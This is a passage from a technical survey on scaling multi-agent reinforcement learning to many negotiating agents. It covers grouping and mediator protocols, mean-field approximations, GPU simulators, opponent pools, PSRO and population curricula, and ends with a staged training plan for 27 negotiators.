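| Groups with swaps, mitigation and savings | 3.79 | 7,630 |

The high output in the last two rows seems to come from negotiating savings, because groups that negotiated only mitigation produced less than regions that did not negotiate at all. Swapping members increased warming and barely changed output. Qin and colleagues report one figure per protocol without the spread between runs, so small differences may be noise.

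Grouping greatly weakened the climate result, which may be partly because a group has fewer chances to become bound by a demand. Qin and colleagues noticed that under the bilateral protocol every region had a mitigation rate of about 90%, which they considered unrealistic. If choices are random, a region in the bilateral protocol has about a 93% chance of committing to the highest rate, compared with about 34% for a group that receives eight demands.

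Voting also has a drawback for the minority, since a region that rejects a demand must still help to meet it if its two partners accept.

### Representatives and mediators

Dynamic grouping is already a simple hierarchy, but group members vote on every demand. In a stronger hierarchy, one representative bargains for the whole group. The members first tell the representative what they need, the representatives make deals with one another, and each group then divides the result. If members negotiate only with their representative, three groups of nine need 48 offers inside the groups and six between them, or 54 in total.

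Deciding what the representative should maximise is difficult. Suppose it can choose between a deal worth 90 to its group, of which it keeps 10, and a deal worth 50, of which it keeps 20. It will choose the second if it learns from its own profit and the first if it learns from the group's total, but in the latter case its reward will not depend on how the 90 is divided. Blocking any deal that leaves a member below its reservation value would protect members from losses, but a member could still get a very small share.

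Hierarchy also makes learning less direct. Each member has less control over its own reward because its profit now depends on what its representative negotiates with the other groups. All eight members have to adapt whenever the representative's policy changes.

A single mediator could replace the representatives. Each of the 27 agents would send it one report and receive one proposal, which again makes 54 messages. But the mediator would need everyone's private values, and agents have a reason to misreport them. If the mediator sets the price halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, a seller with a cost of 40 facing a buyer with a value of 100 would get 70 by reporting truthfully, but 90 by claiming a cost of 80.

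Real negotiations often combine these formats. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* describes how formal sessions at the 2025 COP30 climate conference alternated with bilateral and small-group consultations, while the presidency and ministers led discussions to broker compromises. The parties could still approach one another directly, which a strict hierarchy would prevent.

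### Missing links change the bargain

Fewer counterparts mean fewer possible deals. If each agent has one ideal partner and receives four counterparts at random, its chance of meeting that partner is 4 in 26, or 15%. In a random group of nine, the chance is 31%. Bob is worse off because he needs chips of three colours. If only one agent sells each colour, four random counterparts will include all three sellers about once in 650 draws.

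Removing a link can matter even if it would never have led to a deal. Suppose a machine costs a seller 40 and is worth 100 to a buyer, and the two split the gain equally at a price of 70. If a second seller can supply the same machine at a cost of 55, the first cannot charge much more than 55 without losing the sale. The second seller may never sell anything, so a rule that removes links with few deals would remove its link to the buyer, and the price could go back up to 70. The buyer would lose most of its bargaining power because it would lose its *outside option*, the best it can get elsewhere.

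Rotating the counterparts would preserve some of these options. With four new counterparts per round, an agent could meet all 26 others in seven rounds. Those seven rounds take 756 offers, slightly more than a single all-pairs round. The buyer might also have to wait several rounds to meet the seller it needs.

Limiting only the critic, as MADDPG-K does, avoids these losses. Agents may get a poorer training signal, but they still play the original game. Removing counterparts creates a different game with its own equilibria. In the example, a price of 70 can be stable when the buyer knows only one seller, but in the all-pairs game the buyer could save up to 15 by switching to the other seller. A best-response test for the original game therefore has to give the tested agent access to all 26 counterparts.

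The same caution applies to comparisons between protocols. Rawat notes that the bilateral and club versions of RICE-N produce materially different climate and economic results from the same underlying economy. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* advises comparing methods only within one fixed protocol. Cutting the offers per round from 702 to 108 reduces computation but also changes the problem being solved. The restricted problem is the right one if the real negotiators are equally restricted, as when factories can deal only with their own suppliers and customers.

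## Replacing individual counterparts with a summary of the population

An agent can also keep all 26 counterparts but track a summary of them instead of each one individually. For example, a trader in a large market often needs to know how many others are buying and at what prices, but not who they are. If the summary contains everything that affects an agent's reward, the part of its network that describes the other agents can stay the same size as n grows. Whether this works in negotiation depends on how much it matters who made each offer.

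### Counting actions instead of agents

He, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, use the term *action anonymity* for situations in which only the number of agents taking each action matters. If 27 agents each choose among five actions, they have 5²⁷ joint actions, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁸. Under action anonymity, all joint actions with the same five counts are equivalent. With k actions per agent, the number of possible sets of counts is

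$$\binom{n+k-1}{k-1} = \binom{31}{4} = 31{,}465$$

This is because a row of 27 dots, one per agent, with four dividers can represent any split of the agents into five groups. The row has 31 positions, and choosing which four hold dividers determines the size of each group.

If n agents each choose one of k actions, there are kⁿ joint actions. Counting only how many agents chose each action leaves far fewer possibilities, and for a fixed k their number grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹. With 189 agents and five actions, there are about 56 million possible sets of counts, compared with 10¹³² joint actions. Counting also helps with the offers an agent receives. If there are nine possible offers, 26 incoming ones can form 6.5 × 10²⁴ combinations when the sender matters, but only about 18 million when it doesn't. Counting doesn't help when each action is a whole bundle of 26 offers, because there are so many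 possible bundles that two agents would hardly ever choose the same one.

He et al. tested counting in a simulated company whose employees choose actions that benefit themselves, the company or both. They compared it with a method that uses the average action of an agent's neighbours in a network. The table shows the value of the learned policies with 27 agents.

| Network | Counts of all agents' actions | Average of neighbours' actions |
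|---|---|---|
| All connected | 3,180 | 3,180 |
| Lattice | 3,180 | 2,820 |
| Circle | 3,180 | 2,700 |
| Star | 3,180 | 1,740 |
| Tree | 3,180 | 1,620 |

Counting reached the best possible value every time. Averaging did too when all the agents were connected, since the share of agents taking each action gives the same information as the counts. In the other networks, the averages left out agents who still affected the reward. Across all networks and population sizes, averaging needed about 43% fewer episodes to converge than counting, but it often converged to a worse policy.

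Agents can't always see what all the others did. In *Reinforcement Learning in Many-Agent Settings Under Partial Observability* (2022), a later paper by the same researchers, each agent estimates the population's mix of actions from imperfect observations. The agents' predictions became more accurate as the number of agents grew.

### From pairs of agents to an average

Mean-field learning takes its name from physics, where a *mean field* replaces the separate forces that many particles exert on one another. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to MARL with neural networks. They first assume that the value of a joint action to agent i is an average of separate effects, one for each counterpart:

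$$Q_i(s, a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)$$

They then write each action as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the agent's choice. The average of these lists, $\bar a_i$, gives the share of counterparts taking each action. Each counterpart's action equals this average plus a deviation, $a_j = \bar a_i + \delta_j$, and a Taylor expansion around the average gives

$$Q_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a_i) + \nabla Q_i \cdot \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\delta_j + \text{second-order terms}$$

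The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term disappears. Yang and colleagues argue that the second-order terms are small and tend to cancel if the agents are similar. That leaves $Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a_i)$, in which one agent faces the average action of the others. With five actions, a critic needs five numbers instead of 130 to describe what the other 26 agents do.

The first assumption, that the value splits into pairs, is the riskier one. If it holds, and each effect depends only on what a counterpart does, the shares are enough to calculate the average effect. But it fails for the buyer that needs only one unit, because the offers affect one another's value. Even in a four-employee version of the company, He and colleagues found that splitting the shared reward into pairs led to a total of 12, when the best possible was 13.

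Averaging the prices themselves loses even more information. Suppose 13 sellers ask 50 for a machine and 13 ask 90. The average is 70, the same as if all 26 asked 70. A buyer who values the machine at 100 can earn 50 in the first market but only 30 in the second. The summary therefore has to include the distribution of prices, or at least the lowest one.

Yang and colleagues tested their methods on a task in which each agent contributes a number from 0 to 9 and the group's reward depends on the total. All six methods did well with 100 agents, but only the two mean-field methods learned anything with 500 and 1,000. In battles between armies of 64, mean-field Q-learning won most often. Ordinary Q-learning, in which each agent learns separately, did far better than the mean-field actor-critic method, so using the summary was not enough by itself to make a method competitive.

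Yang and colleagues prove convergence only under a demanding condition. Every situation that arises in training must have an equilibrium that is either the best outcome for all agents or one in which no agent loses if the others deviate. The bargaining version of Chicken has neither kind of equilibrium. They report that learning can converge in practice without this condition.

### Rival buyers and a buyers' cartel

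Much of the theory goes further and assumes infinitely many agents, so that no single one affects the average. Carmona and Laurière distinguish two problems of this kind. In a *mean-field game*, each agent responds as well as it can to the population's behaviour, and that behaviour must itself result from every agent responding this way. In *mean-field control*, a planner chooses one policy for all agents, accounting for how it changes the population.

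The two can have very different solutions. Suppose many identical buyers each choose a quantity q, which is worth 100q − q²/2 to them. The price per unit is 40 plus the average quantity bought.

| | Quantity per buyer | Price | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field game | 30 | 70 | 450 |
| Mean-field control | 20 | 60 | 600 |

In the planner's solution, the buyers act as a cartel and all buy less to keep the price low. But at a price of 60, any one buyer could raise its profit to 800 by buying 40 units. Rival negotiators need a method for the game, because a method for control would train them to collude.

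*Decentralised Learning in Systems with Many, Many Strategic Agents* (Mguni, Jennings and de Cote, 2018) reports that learning in mean-field games converged to Nash equilibria with thousands of agents, in applications from economics and control theory. Each agent needed to observe only its own local state and rewards.

### What changes between 27 agents and 10,000

The infinite model assumes that agents are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two makes no difference. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) states the usual requirements that agents have the same possible observations, actions and reward structure. Each agent's influence on any other must also be small. Under further conditions, the error from using the infinite model for n agents shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it would be about 19 times as large with 27 agents as with 10,000. The actual error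 also depends on a constant that differs from game to game.

Part of the error comes from chance. If each agent independently asks a high price with probability 50%, the share doing so has a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points with 27 agents and 0.5 points with 10,000. In the infinite model, this share is exactly 50%.

The rest comes from each agent's own influence, which can matter much less. Suppose the market above has only 27 buyers, and 26 of them each buy 30 units, the solution for infinitely many buyers. The last buyer does better by buying about 29 units, since its own purchases push up the price, but this raises its profit only from 450 to 450.6.

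A trainer can avoid the error from chance by simulating all 27 agents and giving their networks the actual shares. The only remaining error then comes from what the summary leaves out. Training on the infinite model is faster, but the agents learn to respond to a population that fluctuates less than the one they will face.

Long negotiations can make the infinite model much less accurate. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) proved in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that in some games the number of agents, n, must grow in proportion to 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. With fewer agents, one of them can gain a fixed fraction of the largest possible return by deviating from the model's equilibrium. For the 20 steps of a RICE-N episode, 2ᴴ is about a million. This is a worst case, in which small differences in the population grow from step to step. If they fade,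 the error is at most proportional to H²/√n.

Yardim and colleagues also proved that finding an equilibrium of a mean-field game can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an n-player game. Replacing the other agents with a distribution shortens the description of a bargaining game, but may not make the game easier to solve.

### Planning for 10,000 agents from a sample

Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, used a small sample of agents to plan for a large population. Their method learns from 1,000 recorded episodes. It uses a *diffusion model*, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step, as many image generators do. The model generates trajectories, each of which is a plan of one agent's future states and actions:

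1. It starts with noisy trajectories for about √n agents, which is 100 for a population of 10,000.
2. As it removes the noise, it adjusts each trajectory to the rest of the population and steers it towards higher rewards.
3. At set points, it branches each trajectory into several, until every agent has one.
4. Each agent takes the first action in its trajectory, and the planning starts again.

Li and colleagues compared ten methods on three tasks, with four datasets of varying quality for each. Mean-Field Diffuser scored highest in 10 of 12 comparisons with 1,000 agents and in 11 of 12 with 10,000. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, it scored 75.8 in a battle with 1,000 agents and medium-quality data. The next best method scored 68.4, and a method that modelled all trajectories jointly scored 37.6. Removing the adjustment to the population lowered scores by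 an average of 25 points across the three tasks.

With 10,000 agents, a sample of 50 to 100 was enough for full performance. The whole population still had to be simulated, because the recorded episodes contained all the agents. Sampling works only because the agents are alike. If one agent were the sole supplier of a good, a random sample of 100 would miss it 99% of the time. Li and colleagues leave populations of different agents to future work. The planner maximises the agents' average reward rather than each agent's own, although tests found that individual agents could gain little by deviating.

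### Learning one policy and assigning targets

*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents SALT, a method for teams whose members have to reach a set of targets. SALT trains one policy for a single agent, with the target as an input, and learns the expected cost of getting from any position to any target. It then assigns agents to targets to minimize the total expected cost, which is an *optimal transport* problem. With 27 agents and 27 targets there are about 10²⁸ possible assignments, but a standard algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows only as the cube of the number of agents.

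In a grid world with random disturbances, SALT reached 99% success with up to 128 agents. With eight agents, MAPPO did not reach 70% in 2 billion interactions with the environment. Where both methods reached the same success level, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer interactions. Much of this advantage comes from the structure of the task. SALT used an exact algorithm to decide which agent should go where, while MAPPO had to learn this by trial and error.

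Pezzetti and colleagues also trained SALT with 20 delivery vehicles on a map of southern Manhattan, then used it without retraining for fleets of 1 to 100. Compared with fixed shortest-path routes, it cut median travel time by 14.8% for a single vehicle and by 21.3% for 100. A single vehicle has no others to coordinate with, so most of the improvement probably came from better routing.

SALT's main guarantee holds only if agents don't affect one another's movements. The same kind of separation made it possible to train two policies for 1,000 buildings. A company could use SALT to divide nine suppliers among nine purchasing agents if the suppliers' policies were fixed and one purchase didn't affect another. But the method can't train two rivals to agree on a price.

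### Markets with a going price

A population summary fits negotiation best when many similar traders face a common price. *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (2025) includes a simple example in which a trader with stock x trades at rate a and receives the reward

$$r = -c_1x^2 - c_2a^2 + h\,x\,\bar a$$

The first two terms penalise holding a large position and trading quickly. In the last term, $\bar a$ is the average trading rate. If others are buying, the price rises and a trader who holds stock gains, regardless of who the buyers are.

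Even in such a market, similar agents may need to behave differently. *PowerMarketJax* (2026) simulates 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries, which buy and sell electricity in an auction every 15 minutes. Charging at midday and selling in the evening is profitable if few households do it. When many do, they raise the midday price and lower the evening price until the difference no longer covers their costs. Some households learned to trade this way with separate policies, but none did with a shared policy, although the shared policy earned the highest average profit. A summary of the population would show the households how crowded the market was, but a shared policy could still lead them all to make the same choice.

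Treating counterparts as interchangeable also changes what an agent offers. An agent that can't tell its 26 counterparts apart has no reason to prefer a different offer for each. Its network then needs only nine offer probabilities, and each agent makes one public offer per round. This is a posted-price market, so success in it would not show that the agents can conduct 26 separate negotiations.

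### When it matters who made the offer

Suppose one of a buyer's 26 counterparts is the only seller of a part the buyer needs. If that seller raises its price from 60 to 90, the buyer loses 30, but the average price rises by only 1.15. With 10,000 counterparts, the average would rise by 0.003 and the buyer would still lose 30. Adding agents makes the average a worse summary here, because this seller's influence on the buyer does not shrink as the population grows.

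An average also hides which counterparts keep their promises. If 25 sellers always keep their promises and one never does, the average is 96%. A buyer that knows only this average and pays 60 in advance for a machine worth 100 would expect to gain about 36 from any seller, but it would gain 40 from each reliable seller and lose 60 to the other. The buyer also can't avoid or punish a seller it can't identify, so sellers have less reason to keep their promises.

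When one agent has a veto, the same summary can describe both a deal that goes ahead and one that fails. Suppose a deal worth 100 to one agent is put to the other 26, one of which has a veto. If 25 accept and one refuses, the deal goes ahead unless the refusal came from the agent with the veto. A critic that receives only the counts must give both cases the same value. If each agent is equally likely to be the one refusing, the critic's best estimate is about 96, although the deal is worth either 100 or nothing. Coalitions that can block a deal cause the same problem, and Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude coalitions from their model.

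In some negotiations, a summary can replace only part of the information about counterparts. In RICE-N, a region can predict the temperature using the total emissions of the other 26 regions instead of each region's emissions. It can't combine their proposals in the same way, because each proposal commits a particular pair of regions.

### Keeping some identities

One fix is to divide the agents into types and keep a separate summary for each, as in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020), so that a buyer could distinguish sellers of red chips from sellers of blue ones. Another is to track a few important agents individually and summarise the rest. The table shows the computational demands of this for 27 agents with five actions each.

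| What the critic receives | Numbers needed | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's action | 135 | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| One set of counts | 5 | 31,465 |
| Separate counts for three types of nine agents | 15 | 366 million |
| One named agent and counts for the other 26 | 10 | 137,025 |
| Three named agents and counts for the other 24 | 20 | 2.6 million |

Dividing the population into types makes each group smaller, so chance matters more. With nine agents per type, the share asking a high price in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points instead of 9.6. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) shows that differences between types also add two conditions to the requirement that the population settle reliably: the effect of an agent's type on its behaviour must be limited, and a small change in the mix of types must not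 cause a large change in the equilibrium.

Cui, Fabian and colleagues (2023), in *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model some agents individually and the rest as a population. *Minor* agents affect others only through their distribution, while a *major* agent, such as the sole supplier, can have a large effect by itself. If the minor agents have a finite number of states, the error again shrinks as 1/√n. The guarantees assume a common reward, so they don't cover a supplier bargaining against its customers. Earlier work on mean-field games allowed major agents with opposing interests, but in continuous time. The method also saves little if most of the 27 negotiators are important enough to model individually.

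A weighted average lets a network learn which agents matter. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) does this by keeping the more important neighbours and discarding the rest. If the sole supplier had half of the total weight, its price rise of 30 would change the average by 15 instead of 1.15. But the average would still mix its price with those of other sellers, so the buyer could not tell the supplier's exact price.

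For all-pairs negotiation, the summary may work better only as background. When agent 5 negotiates with agent 9, its network could receive agent 9's offers and past behaviour in full, and a summary of the other 25 counterparts. One network could then handle every negotiation without growing with n, as with the laptop buyer that Bagga and colleagues trained. But none of the mean-field experiments had agents making separate offers to individual counterparts, so the combination is untested with dozens of learning negotiators.

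## Staging the training run: simulators, opponents and growing populations

Once the format and networks are settled, running the training involves generating enough episodes in a simulator, deciding which agents learn at any moment and which opponents they face, and choosing whether to start with all 27 negotiators or with a few.

### Simulating thousands of negotiations at once

In older systems, a CPU ran the simulation while a GPU ran the networks, and copying data between them took much of the time. *WarpDrive* (2021) keeps everything on one GPU. Each copy of the simulation occupies one block of threads, and each agent has its own thread, so the GPU calculates all the agents' moves in parallel. With 2,000 copies of a game of tag, going from five agents to 1,000 slowed training by only about 55%.

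One thread per agent suits tag, where each agent makes a single move. In a negotiation among 27 agents, each agent makes 26 offers, so a program might give each offer its own thread. A block on current Nvidia cards holds at most 1,024 threads, so the 702 threads for 27 agents would fit into one block, but the 35,532 for 189 agents would not.

Several later simulators also run many copies in parallel. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt common test games, including a StarCraft-like battle with 27 learning units. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) built a fighting game for two teams of five. *GzDRL* (2026) simulates drones. The table gives speeds for simulation alone, without learning.

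| Simulation | Agents | Copies | Steps per second | Agent steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag (*WarpDrive*) | 5 | 2,000 | 9.8 million | 49 million |
| | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.9 million | 2.9 billion |
| Battle (Rutherford and colleagues) | 5 | 10,000 | 2.7 million | 13.5 million |
| | 27 | 10,000 | 190,000 | 5.1 million |
| Drones (*GzDRL*) | 2 | 32 | 35,500 | 71,000 |
| | 20 | 32 | 3,200 | 64,000 |
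| Team fight (Hawili and colleagues) | 10 | 1,024 | 50,400 | 504,000 |

One step moves every agent in one copy of the simulator, so with 27 agents it counts as 27 agent steps. *NetForge RL* (2026) warns that reporting agent steps as steps inflates speed by a factor of the number of agents. With 27 agents, a claim of "5 million steps per second" may mean about 190,000 steps per second.

The machines and games differ, so only comparisons within one simulation mean much. In the drone simulation, agent steps per second hardly change as drones are added, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to their number. The battle simulation slows down more sharply, running 14 times slower with 27 learning units than with five. Tag scales much better because its agents have little to calculate and the processor has unused threads.

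Adding copies of the simulation also stops helping at some point. In *HARL-A* (2025), a four-robot simulation stopped gaining speed at about 5,000 copies, or 20,000 robots in total. If the same total applied to negotiators, the limit for 27 agents would be about 740 copies. Memory can run out before then. In a more detailed version of tag, *WarpDrive* could not train more than 45 agents with 2,000 copies on one card.

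Rutherford and colleagues report that their software trains up to 12,500 times faster than earlier software when it does many training runs at once, but only about 14 times faster for a single run. In one test, it completed 1,024 runs of a small task in 198 seconds, while the older software needed over an hour for one. The speed-up across many runs matters for negotiation because researchers need repeated runs to find out whether agents settle on different equilibria.

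### Replacing a slow simulator with a network

Some simulators are too slow even when many copies run at once. Lassen and colleagues had this problem with a climate model and replaced it with a neural network. They trained the network on the original model's output for 20,000 emission paths, which they made by randomly raising or lowering the yearly growth of five gases by up to 7.5%. Their agents could change growth by at most 5%, so the network would seldom receive inputs unlike its training data. Its typical error was about 0.0004 °C on paths with up to 2.5 °C of warming.

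Even if a network is accurate on test data, agents trained on it may learn different behaviour than they would on the original model, because small errors can change what they explore and where they settle. With four agents, Lassen and colleagues could train on both the network and the original model, and the average policy was the same. With ten agents, they could train only on the network, so they replayed 1,000 emission paths from that run through the original model. The paths ranked almost exactly the same under both models (a rank correlation of 0.997). This suggests the network was accurate for the paths these agents produced, but it doesn't show whether agents trained on the original model would have produced different ones.

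This works for a climate or a production line because the rules stay the same throughout training, but a network that imitated the 26 other negotiators would go out of date as soon as they learned something.

### Why speed does not cure instability

A fast simulator can keep researchers from giving up on a method too early. In the team fight, all six learning methods that Hawili and colleagues tried were still losing to scripted opponents after 40 million steps. After 250 million, the best method won 579 of 600 games against the same opponents. That training took about four hours on one graphics card. With a slower simulator, the researchers might have stopped at 40 million steps and concluded that the methods didn't work.

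More episodes also reduce noise, but they do not prevent cycles. The players in the random games and the two-seller market described earlier cycled even though they learned from exact averages, which is what an infinitely fast simulator would provide.

Faster simulation also doesn't change the agents' incentives. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues trained their four countries with the fast climate network, and without penalties the countries still did worse than if all had made an equal effort. Their test of a single defector shows why. Under equal effort, each country earns −21.78. A country that cuts its effort earns −21.69 and leaves the others with −21.87, so faster simulation only helps a country learn sooner that it gains by doing less.

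Speed helps with instability indirectly, because a trainer can afford larger batches and smaller policy changes, and so needs many more updates.

### Who learns, and when

If all 27 negotiators learn at once, each batch of episodes trains every agent, but each agent adapts to policies that are about to change. The opposite approach is to freeze 26 agents while one learns. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that the learner then faces a stationary problem, so the usual single-agent guarantees apply to its update. But if every agent needs 100 updates, taking turns requires 2,700 batches, compared with 100 when all the agents learn together. The problem also stays stationary only until the next agent's turn, and rivals who take turns can keep countering one another's strategies indefinitely, as in rock-paper-scissors.

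HAPPO, the method of Kuba and colleagues that updates agents in turn, avoids the extra data by using one batch for all of them. It relies on an identity that holds for any team with a common reward:

$$A(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(s, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}, a_m)$$

The left side is the advantage of the joint action. Each term on the right is the advantage of agent m's action, given the actions of the agents before it in the order. The team's expected return can't fall if each agent changes its policy only when this raises its own term by more than a penalty for the size of the change. Otherwise, the agent can leave its policy alone, which keeps its term at zero. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places HAPPO in a wider family of methods with this property, in which the agents update in random order.

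The single batch records how the earlier agents behaved before their updates, so HAPPO multiplies agent m's advantage by the same kind of weight that corrects old replay records, calculated over the agents that have already updated. If each earlier agent has changed the probability of its action by 20%, the weight for the 27th agent can be anywhere from 0.003 to 114. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, showed that the resulting noise can grow exponentially with an agent's place in the order. In their example, the average squared weight is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$, or about 19,000 for the 27th agent. They saw the same pattern when they trained 17 agents that each moved some joints of a simulated humanoid, where the variance reached a million. They clipped the weights to reduce the noise, and this beat the methods they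 compared it with on most tasks, but it also means that later agents no longer account fully for what earlier ones changed.

Another option is to collect new episodes after every update, as the analysis in *SAT* (2026) assumes for teams of language models. This removes the need for weights but again requires 27 batches. Even then, sequential updating adds an error term to the convergence proof in *TRIDENT* (2026), and that term grows with the square of the number of agents.

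Rival negotiators have no common reward, so HAPPO's guarantee doesn't cover them, though updating in turn may still calm their training.

Agents can also learn at different speeds. If sellers take much smaller steps than buyers, the buyers can almost catch up with each change the sellers make, so they face a nearly unchanging problem. But the difference in speed can determine which agent earns more. In the bargaining version of Chicken, suppose both agents start by holding firm half the time. Conceding earns more as long as the other agent holds firm more than a third of the time, so both begin to concede more often. The fast learner is the first to hold firm less than a third of the time. The slow learner then does better by holding firm, and training ends with the slow learner earning 7 and the fast one 2. A trainer who changes learning rates to stabilise a run should check whether profits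 have changed too.

### Choosing the opponents

The simplest choice is *self-play*, in which agents face only the current policies. Agents trained this way may learn habits that work only among themselves. Hawili and colleagues tested this by replacing one member of their best team with an agent trained for the same role by another method. The team did worse in 24 of 25 cases, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game, and the other four members hardly adjusted. These agents were teammates, not rivals, but a negotiator similarly depends on its counterpart because it needs the counterpart's agreement. If 27 agents have learned to exchange absurd offers until round five and then split the difference, an outsider who opens with a fair price may fail to reach a deal.

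A single frozen opponent isn't a cure. Hawili and colleagues cite a football simulation in which an agent learned to beat a frozen earlier agent and then played poorly against the game's built-in bot. Their own training used a pool:

| Opposing team | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Current policy | 60% |
| One of the 12 newest saved copies | 20% |
| One of six fixed trained models | 15% |
| One of two scripts | 5% |

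They chose the final version of each policy partly by its results against one script and one trained model that it had not faced in training.

With 26 counterparts, a trainer has to decide whether to draw from such a pool once per episode or once per seat. Drawing per seat gives each negotiator about 16 counterparts running current policies, five saved copies, four fixed models and one script. This reduces instability because only about 60% of an agent's counterparts change when the current policies do. But the agent almost never faces only unfamiliar counterparts, as it sometimes would if the trainer drew once per episode.

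*Leagues* add special-purpose opponents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program from 2019, trained its main agents alongside *exploiters*, whose only task was to find weaknesses in the others, and kept saved copies of all agents as opponents. In a negotiation, an exploiter might learn that the main policy always gives in just before the deadline. The main policy would then have to unlearn this habit, which self-play might never penalize.

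### Policy-space response oracles

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a method from 2017, builds the pool more systematically:

1. Give each agent one or more candidate policies.
2. Play the candidates against one another and record the average rewards in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game in which each agent chooses a candidate, and find an equilibrium, usually a random mix.
4. For each agent, train a new policy against frozen counterparts drawn from that mix.
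5. Add the new policies to the candidates and repeat until they no longer bring a gain.

Each training run in step 4 has only one learner, so it avoids non-stationarity, but the step requires many runs. Going from one candidate to five for each of 27 distinct negotiators takes 108 runs.

The table is the bigger obstacle, because 27 distinct players with five candidates each have 5²⁷ combinations, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁸. Playing each combination once would take about 236,000 years at a million games per second.

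If the agents are interchangeable and choose from the same five candidates, counting how many agents choose each candidate reduces this to 31,465 combinations, as it did for five actions. A thousand games for each combination would take half a minute at the same speed. With three types of nine agents each, there are still 366 million combinations, so symmetry within types may not be enough.

When deals are unrelated, a different shortcut is to give each of the 351 pairs its own table of 25 entries, for a total of 8,775. This doesn't work if the deals share a budget.

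Sampling works in every case. A trainer can estimate how well each agent's five candidates do against counterparts drawn from the current mix, instead of filling in the table. That requires 135 averages, or 135,000 games at a thousand games per average. The estimates hold only for that mix, so the trainer must repeat them whenever the mix changes, but a hundred repetitions take only 13.5 million games. The samples may still miss a rare combination that matters, such as two particular sellers both holding out.

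### Starting small and adding agents

A *population curriculum* starts with a few agents and adds more as they learn. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this early on with up to 40 agents in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used a version of MADDPG whose networks accept any number of other agents, and doubled the population at each stage by cloning every agent. The clones began with identical weights and then diverged.

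Agents that do well in a small group won't always adapt best to a large one, so Long and colleagues added selection. In a game with wolves and sheep, they kept two sets of agents for each species. Each set could combine with itself or with the other set of its species, giving three larger sets per species and nine pairings of wolves and sheep. They trained all nine pairings and kept the two best sets of each species for the next stage.

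The game grew from three sheep and two wolves to 24 sheep and 16 wolves, and each animal had its own reward. At the largest size, sheep trained with the full method earned about ten times as much reward as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. Cloning without selection made almost no difference with ten animals but clearly helped with 20 and 40. The comparison may overstate the full method's advantage, because all the sheep faced wolves trained with that method, which the other sheep had never met.

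Long and colleagues select sets by their average reward, which would need care in negotiation. If all 27 negotiators had the same role, the average reward would be their average profit, which doesn't depend on prices. Selection would then favour groups that close more deals rather than better bargainers.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) train robots to fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel and leave digital traces that other robots can read. Their curriculum starts with two robots learning together, then adds one at a time, with each new robot learning from scratch while the others are frozen. With the traces but without the curriculum, five robots could still get stuck. With both, eight robots made 110 deliveries per episode, compared with 35 for separate Q-learners and two for MAPPO.

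Four robots had already managed 115, so the last four added nothing, and some robots learned to stay out of the way. Staying out of the way is sensible in a team, but an idle negotiator earns no profit. Freezing the veterans also gives them an advantage over newcomers. In Chicken, a newcomer that meets a veteran that always holds firm can only learn to concede. All the agents therefore need to train together for a further period after the newcomers have caught up.

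How much of their training agents can carry over to a larger group depends partly on the design of their networks. *SPECTra* (2025) reports good transfer from battles of five against five to ten against ten. It also found that an earlier network, which could accept any number of units, learned much worse as the number of units rose. In negotiation, a network with a separate group of outputs for each counterpart needs new weights to handle more counterparts, while a network that handles them one at a time can keep the same weights.

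As the population grows, knowledge about a single deal should transfer best, such as how to refuse prices below cost, read the deadline and recognise a bluff. Agents must relearn anything that depends on the alternatives, since a price of 70 may be fair with one seller in the market and foolish with nine. The critic's estimates will also be wrong at first, because an agent with 26 possible deals can earn far more than one with two. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, recommends increasing the population gradually and keeping the reward structure the same, but adds that MARL researchers have explored curricula too little.

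### A plan for the 27 negotiators

The following untested plan shows how these choices could fit together. Its thresholds are only examples. It assumes three types of negotiator, with one policy and one critic per type, and networks that handle one counterpart at a time. The population grows from one agent of each type to three of each, and then to nine of each.

| Stage | Agents (offers per round) | What learns | What stays frozen | Safe to go on when |
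|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (6) | One policy at a time | Scripts in the other two seats | The policy earns more than a simple script against scripts it has not met |
| 2 | 3 (6) | All three policies, in small steps | Saved copies in about a third of seats | Offers in a fixed set of test situations have stopped changing, in most of ten runs |
| 3 | 9 (72) | Critics first, then all policies | Policies, until the critics' errors level off; afterwards saved copies as in stage 2 | The stage 2 test holds, and the new policies beat the stage 2 policies in a group of nine |
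| 4 | 27 (702) | As in stage 3 | As in stage 3 | The same tests hold with 27 agents |
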